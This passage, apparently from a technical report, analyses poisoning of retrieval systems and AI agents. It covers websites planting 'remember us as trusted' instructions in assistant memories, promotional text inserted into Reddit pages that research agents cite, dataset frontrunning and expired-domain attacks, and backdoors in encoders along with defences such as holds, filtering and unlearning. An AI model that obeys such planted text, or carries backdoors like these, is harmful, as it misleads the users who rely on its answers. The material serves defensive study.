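Google also lets customers adapt its encoders by training them on labelled examples the customers supply. According to Google Cloud's *Tune text embeddings*, this improves results on public retrieval benchmarks by up to 41%, and by 12% on average. A customer could tune an encoder once and then freeze it, so these figures are not evidence for continual training either.

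### Live indexes and pinned encoders

Microsoft uses a live index for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. It indexes new documents in a user's mailbox almost immediately. Each day it adds new files on SharePoint sites (shared workspaces) that at least two people can access, while changes to files already in the index take effect immediately.

Someone with a stolen account can exploit this timing, because a new file may take a day to reach the index but an edit to an existing file takes effect immediately. An operator who relied on the daily schedule to review new material would therefore miss the edits.

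Microsoft states that it does not use customers' prompts, responses or indexed data to train foundation models, the large language models that act as generators. That statement does not cover the encoder or the ranking. Microsoft's search ranks results using signals about each user and their close colleagues, so results can change with people's behaviour even if no neural network does. Copilot has a live index, but Microsoft's description does not establish that the whole retriever is frozen.

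The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, runs all its encoders on virtual machines that it manages, so no outside provider can withdraw a version it still uses. The project's *AI In Production* explains that if a provider shuts down a hosted encoder, the operator can still group the stored vectors by similarity, but can't encode new queries or documents to compare with them. The operator then has to re-encode the entire archive with another model.

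The project describes a hypothetical archive of 100 billion documents that costs $10 million to encode, or a hundredth of a cent per document. If the provider replaced the encoder every six months, the operator would pay $20 million a year, plus the cost of rebuilding the search index and running two systems during each change. At the same price per document, re-encoding 300,000 advisories would cost $30, far less than the advisory team would spend on testing the new encoder.

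For a small collection, a forced change is therefore mainly a security problem. If the provider gives little notice, the team may have to choose between an encoder it hasn't tested and no vector search at all. The project suggests either hosting the model or negotiating a contract that guarantees how long a version will remain available. Self-hosting can still fail in the long run because the software the model depends on may become obsolete.

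### What security agencies recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies regard drift as natural and, rather than recommend freezing models, tell operators to update them regularly. They also want operators to retest a model each time new data or user feedback enters it, and to protect that data as carefully as the original training data. For a system like Glean's, this means treating a click as training data as soon as the system records it.

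To establish provenance, the agencies recommend keeping a signed log of where each item came from and what happened to it, which people can add to but not alter. They also recommend storing a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the data, and having whoever revises an item sign the new version. In the advisory tool, these records would show who changed the fixed version of Halden from 4.2 to 4.0. They wouldn't show which number is right, and the agencies give a similar warning about signed metadata for media files.

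The guidance describes two inexpensive ways to poison public datasets. The first targets datasets that are lists of web addresses. Attackers can buy expired domains from the list and replace their content. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Operators can detect the replacement by checking the content against a hash made when the list was compiled. The second targets datasets copied on a known schedule. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month, so attackers can edit pages just before the copy and leave editors no time to correct them. One analysis found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying pages in a random order or holding edits for review before releasing the copy. An operator who freezes a corpus on a fixed date each quarter has the same problem and can use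 the same remedies.

The agencies also suggest a rule for distinguishing drift from poisoning, which is that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. Like a small step size, this rule would help against bursts but not against patient attackers. It could also cause false alarms in a security tool, because a serious new flaw can bring hundreds of legitimate documents and searches within hours. An abrupt change is therefore weak evidence of an attack on its own, though it is a good reason to delay training until someone has looked at it.

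### Companies that write to assistants' memories

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that some websites use "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to plant recommendations in AI assistants. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction, it becomes a record in a self-updating store, added through the visitor's own account.

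Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses promoting themselves, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website, which explains why so many unrelated companies used similar wording.

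The 50 real requests were attempts, counted whether or not they succeeded. An attempt can change someone's decision only if a user clicks the button, the assistant saves the instruction, and the saved record alters a later recommendation. Microsoft's researchers showed in a demonstration with an invented website that an assistant could save the instruction, but they did not report how often the real requests succeeded at any of these steps. They say the effects differed between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

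The search covered links in email, which also affects who appears in the sample. Someone who wants to steal data has more reason than a marketing company to hide the instruction in a document or web page, where this search would not find it. So these 50 cases don't show that most people who manipulate memories are advertisers.

### Planted text in research agents' sources

A research agent is a language model that breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Its weights can stay frozen while its corpus is the live web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measures how much of that corpus comes from sites where the public can post, and what happens when someone adds promotional text there.

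The researchers gave 176 questions to three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. The questions were variations on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing antivirus software. They chose topics where people often rely on advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

Eight platforms for user content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 16.7% of the pages retrieved by Co-STORM, 18.7% of those retrieved by STORM and 23.4% of those retrieved by OmniThink. Reddit alone supplied about 12% to 13% of each agent's pages. The eight platforms don't include smaller forums, such as the one run by the internet provider Xfinity, which some of the agents' reports cited. Some pages are more open to strangers than others, since anyone can reply to most Reddit threads but only the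 owner of a YouTube video can change its title or description.

The same pages often came up for different versions of a question. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-content page that appeared for two or more questions. One YouTube video appeared for all 11 questions that compared two vacuum cleaners. An attacker who can post on a page that keeps appearing therefore doesn't have to guess how someone will phrase a question.

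The researchers simulated the attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added text recommending an invented product, restaurant or service. In the main test, they added about 13 words to the page's search-result extract, which was typically about 25 words long. In another test, they added about 130 words to the end of a full Reddit thread. The agent saw the added text only if it retrieved the page by itself.

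As in a fixed collection, an attack succeeds if the agent retrieves the planted text and then repeats its claim in the report. The table gives percentages for each step and for all reports.

| Test | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page, short extract: agent received the text | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| One page, short extract: mention, given receipt | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| One page, short extract: mention in all reports | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
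| Three pages, short extract: mention in all reports | 40.9 | 45.8 | 32.8 |
| Three pages, full thread: mention in all reports | 18.8 | 30.7 | 18.3 |

Of the reports written after the agent had received the planted text, 38% to 51% mentioned the invented name. The study's abstract wrongly describes these figures as the share of reports that cited the text. With one altered page, the name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports.

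The results for full threads are probably more realistic. The test with short extracts assumes that the search engine would choose the attacker's sentence for its extract, which isn't guaranteed for a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. In both tests, the researchers targeted the pages that each agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs, and a real attacker who could only use the search engine might choose worse targets. Placing the text low in a thread worked against the attack, since text higher up would be more likely to reach the agent. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer generator might accept more or fewer of the claims.

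Success also depended on the subject. Once the agents received the text, they mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was less likely to treat an unknown currency as credible. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the altered page, because few user-content pages came up for more than one question.

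The study compared the sources cited in commercial agents' reports but did not attack the agents, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. An agent can also use a page without citing it, so the low figure for OpenAI does not prove that its agent is safe.

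### What Reddit's moderators noticed

Companies already try to influence AI systems through public posts. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because, they said, companies were posting there to influence the answers of AI search engines. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) dates the announcement to late May 2026. The moderators had no way to observe whether any chatbot's answers had changed.

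Zhang and colleagues then tested the possible effect of such posts. They gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and inserted a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The agent received the inserted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10%). The mention rate was about a third of that in the main test, mostly because the questions were more varied and the altered pages came up less often.

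### Blocking user content

The simplest defence is to remove the eight platforms from the search results. With Co-STORM, this reduced the average number of sources per question from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent did not search for replacements. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blocking makes the reports less useful. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the generator writes and can't measure the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible for questions like how to cancel an Xfinity contract, where customers may know things that aren't on the company's help page. But the argument concerns only the score's limits, and nobody asked users which reports helped them more. For the advisory tool, blocking general discussion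 sites would probably remove little useful information, although researchers sometimes publish details of a new flaw on a forum or blog before the vendor responds.

Another defence is a common filter that removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict. It can catch the gibberish passages that some attacks on encoders produce, but here the planted text was easier to predict than ordinary Reddit comments, so the filter would have removed more honest text than planted text. The researchers also calculated that having a language model check every user-content page would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, but they did not test how much planted text this would catch.

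### Why reported attacks don't give an attack rate

None of these cases can show whether frozen or updating systems suffer more attacks. The number of attacks that people report depends on how many systems are exposed, how often attackers succeed and how often someone notices:

reported attacks = exposed systems × attacks per system × share that someone detects.

Suppose attackers poison 10 of 200 frozen systems and 20 of 200 updating ones. If operators detect and report 80% of the attacks on frozen systems but only 20% of those on updating ones, they will report eight and four attacks respectively. Frozen systems would then seem twice as vulnerable, even though they were poisoned half as often.

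Poisoned text is probably detected more often than poisoned encoder weights. Moderators can see a planted Reddit post, and a user can open an assistant's list of saved memories and find a strange entry. Poison in an encoder's weights leaves no text to read, and the only symptom may be a badly ranked document for a question that few people ask. The lack of well-known cases of someone poisoning a company's encoder through clicks is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

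The number of exposed systems is also unknown. Microsoft's researchers did not say how many people saw or clicked the buttons they found, and companies rarely disclose whether their encoder learns from use. The systems also differ in who can write to the corpus. Glean's customers search mostly private documents, while research agents read the open web. That difference alone could explain a gap in attack rates, regardless of whether the weights are updated.

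An operator like Glean, which regularly trains hundreds of separate encoders, could directly measure part of the difference between frozen and updated models. It could freeze the encoders of some randomly chosen, consenting customers for six months, keep updating those of a similar group, and compare how often users in each group find what they need. To compare security, it would also have to plant the same harmless test documents and false clicks in both groups, because waiting for real attackers would again count only the attacks that someone noticed.

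## Tests of delayed, filtered and reversible updates

Operators can keep a trusted frozen version of a model, check new material before training on it, and replace the frozen version only with one that passes a test. This is a middle course between freezing the model permanently and training it on whatever arrives. Operators use these checks to decide whether to use a new model, whereas drift-triggered retraining only covers when to train one.

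The advisory team could do this in five steps:

1. **Hold:** store new documents, clicks and corrections for a fixed time, with the date and source of each.
2. **Filter:** remove items that someone has since withdrawn, or that make a trial model worse.
3. **Compare:** train a candidate encoder on the remaining items, then run it and the frozen encoder on the same protected queries, a set with known answers that outsiders can't see or change.
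4. **Release:** if the candidate passes, re-encode the corpus and switch to the new encoder and index together.
5. **Keep a way back:** save the old encoder with its index, and keep adding new documents to both indexes.

The last step requires two indexes because the old encoder can't search vectors produced by the new one. A small collection needs little extra storage for this. The vectors for 300,000 advisories take up about 0.9 gigabytes, so a year of monthly versions would take up about 11 gigabytes.

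### Rejecting items that make a model worse

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a well-known test for the filtering step. It presents an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are common in spam. In this "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels these emails as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

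Their defence, "reject on negative impact", trains the filter with and without each new message Q:

impact(Q) = average of [correct after training on T and Q − correct after training on T alone].

Here T is a random set of 20 training messages, and "correct" is the number of right answers on 50 other labelled messages. The researchers averaged the impact over five random draws and rejected Q if the average was strongly negative.

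They tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values separated the two groups perfectly. The tiny training sets made the attacks easier to detect, because one message among 21 can have a large effect. The effect of one pair among the 58,900 in Natural Questions would be much harder to notice.

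Some of the same researchers later ran a larger test with about 1,000 messages in each inbox. The defence again rejected every dictionary email, along with about 3% of normal messages. When there was no attack, it lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%.

The defence was much weaker against a "focused attack", which is meant to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the email will probably include. The next table shows how often the filter still classified the target email as legitimate in the larger test.

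| Share of the target's words that the attacker guessed | Without the defence (%) | With the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 79 |
| 30% | 30 | 36 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 19 |
| 90% | 0 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 21 |

The defence removed only a quarter of the attack emails, even when the attacker knew every word of the target email. The labelled messages it uses for testing seldom resemble the target, so an attack on the target hardly changes the test score. A poisoned training pair about one Halden flaw could go undetected for the same reason.

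Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that their method assumes the operator has enough labelled data to set some aside for testing and has trained the first model on clean data. A trusted frozen version can meet the second requirement only if its training data really was clean. If that data was poisoned, both models in the comparison may have the same flaw.

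Testing items one at a time is also slow, because 1,000 items require 1,000 rounds of training, as Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) note in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*. They instead train one model on everything, remove the examples whose labels have a low probability under this model, and train again. They count this as two rounds, although the full procedure repeats until the results settle. In their tests, it worked when up to 10% of the data was poisoned. But it is designed to find wrong labels, and the grammar-error backdoor had none, since every poisoned document answered its question.

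The advisory team could save time by testing whole batches. If one bad item visibly harms a batch of 1,000, the team can find it in about ten rounds by repeatedly testing half of the remaining items. The search fails if visible harm requires dozens of poisoned items acting together, because each half may contain too few.

### Choosing the protected queries

The comparison between the candidate and the frozen encoder can miss a targeted attack for the same reason. Suppose a backdoor affects one query in 10,000, and the team has 2,000 protected queries chosen at random. The chance that the set includes at least one affected query is

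1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18%.

Even then, one wrong answer would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice in an average.

The team can do better by listing the queries where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as queries for the fixed version of each product the company runs, and rejecting any candidate that gets one of them wrong when the frozen encoder gets it right. To hide the Halden advisory, an attacker would then have to change the results for other wordings without changing those for the listed queries. This rule is stricter than one based on an average, so it will also block some harmless updates.

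Testing a list of important queries won't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. To look for one, the team could run the frozen and updated encoders on analysts' real queries for a week, show analysts only the frozen encoder's results, and inspect the queries for which the results differ most. This needs no labels in advance. It might reveal a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a grammar error, but attackers can avoid using a rare trigger until after the release.

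If each monthly version only has to score within half a percentage point of the previous one, accuracy could fall by six points in a year without any version failing. Comparing every candidate with the same frozen version prevents this gradual loss. However, someone has to keep the protected answers up to date. When Halden replaces version 4.2 with 4.3, an encoder that finds the new advisory will be marked wrong if the protected answer is still the 4.2 advisory. An attacker who can influence revisions to the answers can influence which models pass.

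### How long to hold new material

A hold gives people time to discover poison before the system uses it. Suppose that the time until someone finds and removes a poisoned item follows an exponential distribution with an average of 3 days. The chance of discovery is then the same every day, however long the item has already survived. The share that outlasts a hold of h days is

share remaining = exp(−h/3).

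A 7-day hold lets through exp(−7/3), or about 10%, of poisoned items. Those items stay in use for 3 days on average, so the average across all poisoned items falls from 3 days to about 0.3. But every genuine advisory arrives a week late, and each further tenfold reduction in poison requires a hold 6.9 days longer.

Careful attackers weaken this protection. In the last column of the next table, we assume that 20% of poisoned items are plausible falsehoods that take an average of 60 days to discover, while the other 80% still take 3 days.

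| Length of hold | Poison remaining, all discovered in 3 days on average (%) | Poison remaining, with 20% harder to discover (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 72 | 77 |
| 3 days | 37 | 48 |
| 7 days | 10 | 26 |
| 14 days | 1 | 17 |

With these invented figures, extending the hold from one week to two removes almost all the remaining crude poison but only about a tenth of the plausible falsehoods.

Measurements from Wikipedia suggest that real discovery times have a long tail. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated how long editors took to reverse bad edits over 18 months. Half of the reversals came within five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour and 10% took more than a day. An exponential distribution with the same median would put only 0.02% above an hour. The data include only edits that someone eventually reversed,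 so they leave out false statements that nobody noticed.

Delaying an update helps only if someone examines the new material in the meantime. Other readers may challenge a public advisory while the team waits, but nobody outside the company can see a false click in its logs. If analysts usually find bad documents by using the search tool, keeping new documents out of it also removes the main way of finding the bad ones.

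Urgent advisories need to be available sooner, because a week's delay could leave the company exposed to a flaw that attackers are already using. The team could add advisories from a vendor's verified account to the index immediately and mark them as unreviewed, but keep them out of the training data until the hold ends. The delay can be shorter for the index because a document is easier to delete from an index than from a model's weights.

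Attackers would have good reason to target the faster route. The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* adopted false claims when there was no competing correct account, as is often the case on the day a flaw becomes public. A recency rule would make this worse by favouring the newest document. The team should therefore judge an item's urgency by its verified source, not by a date or the word "critical" in the text.

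### Snapshots that change before or after a check

A check applies only to the text that someone examined. Carlini and colleagues measured both dataset attacks that the security agencies warn about. In the first, which they call split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains and replaces their content.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60 a year. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

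To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate experiment on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total. After training on the altered dataset, the model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out the attack and found none.

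Checking each download against a published hash prevents this attack, but a hash also changes when a website resizes or recompresses an image. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the available images, most of them probably harmless.

A simpler option is for the advisory team to save the full text of each advisory it approves. At an assumed 10 kilobytes each, 300,000 advisories would take up 3 gigabytes. If the hash of an advisory on the vendor's site changes, the tool can keep using the saved text while the new version goes through the same checks as a new document.

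An attacker can also alter a page just before a scheduled copy, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia's copying process takes nearly a day and copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach most articles. They estimated that 6.5% of English articles were open to this attack. In other languages, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimates did not account for bans and limits on editing, which would make a large attack harder.

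If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, as one of the agencies' remedies would require, and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to find a bad edit, the copy would miss about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of bad edits. This assumes that attackers don't use other accounts to restore an edit after someone removes it. If Wikipedia instead held each copy for review and applied only corrections from trusted moderators, Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the hold from five minutes to a day would reduce surviving vandalism by a factor of five.

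Neither hashes nor random timing can stop a false statement that reviewers believe.

### Deleting a document from the index

If poison passes every check, recovery depends on whether the model has trained on it. Suppose the encoder is frozen and P is the set of planted documents in the corpus D′. Deleting them restores the original search results:

R(q, D′ without P) = R(q, D).

The operator still has to find the documents and any summaries or cached answers based on them. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tested automatic deletion in a system that controls military drones and robots according to 60 stored rules. A single planted rule reached the generator for 17 of 20 commands. Their defence permanently deletes any retrieved rule with an unusual vector, for example one that doesn't clearly belong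 to any of the system's three rule categories. They report that it kept every planted rule from the generator, even when a quarter of the rules were planted.

The test favoured the defence because the attack mixed vocabulary from all three categories. An attacker who imitated only one category might be harder to detect. Permanent deletion is also risky in a system that depends on its rules, since a false alarm would delete a genuine rule. Moving suspicious documents to a separate store would protect the generator equally well and let the operator restore them.

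Solanki and colleagues also describe RAGForensics, a method for tracing poisoned texts after someone has detected an attack. Such tracing matters for plausible falsehoods, which may look normal until an analyst finds that an answer was wrong.

### Removing poison from the weights

Machine unlearning tries to remove a training example's effect on the weights without retraining the whole model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the deleted data. This standard is sensible for privacy, where the operator knows which data to remove.

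A method can meet this standard and still fail to remove the effects of poisoning. Suppose an attacker contributes 500 training pairs and the advisory team identifies 300. If the team deletes those 300 and retrains from scratch, the new encoder still learns from the other 200, which may be enough to recreate the backdoor.

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tested this problem on image classifiers. They poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training images and varied how many of those the defender had identified, from one to all. They measured how much of the poison's effect each method removed, that is, how far it restored correct classification of images with the trigger. Across the main tests, full retraining without the identified images removed 40.68%. An older unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed 83.41% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.68%. Their improved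 version of SSD removed 93.72% and lowered accuracy by 1.41%.

SSD can beat retraining because it doesn't train on the remaining poison. It estimates how important each weight is to the known poisoned examples (I_poison) and to the training data as a whole (I_all). If I_poison is more than α times I_all, it shrinks the weight:

new weight = old weight × min(λ × I_all / I_poison, 1).

The operator chooses α and λ. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with an importance of 0.5 for the poison and 0.02 for all the data shrinks to 4% of its original value. If its importance for the poison were only 0.03, the weight would not change. Undiscovered examples that use the same trigger probably depend on many of the same weights, so shrinking those weights removes the effect of these examples too. If the attacker used several unrelated triggers and the operator found examples of only one, shrinking the weights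 might not remove the effects of the others.

The success of unlearning also depends on the kind of poison. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers. The methods' effectiveness varied greatly from one attack to another, even though the operator knew all the poisoned examples. Results could differ for retrieval encoders because they have no fixed classes and a backdoor can change the ranking of many documents at once.

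Yoon and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of further training after unlearning brought back information that a language model had apparently forgotten. Storing the weights at lower precision sometimes had the same effect. A backdoor that seems to have been removed could therefore return in a later update, so operators should test every new version for it again.

*Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack on unlearning itself, in which users submit data designed to be slow to remove and then ask the operator to delete it. The attack works against approximate unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data. An operator who plans to accept updates quickly and undo the bad ones later would be especially exposed.

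A team that returns to a saved version doesn't have to identify every poisoned example, but it does need to know reliably when the attack began. A version trained only on data collected before then contains none of the attack's poison, which is also why the older classifiers in temporal aggregation are safe. If the earliest poisoned pair the team has found arrived on 3 June, the May version may be clean, but the attacker may have sent earlier pairs that nobody has found. Going back to the March version is safer but loses more training.

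The advisory tool would still have the advisories published since then if the team had kept adding them to the old index, although the older encoder might rank some of them too low.
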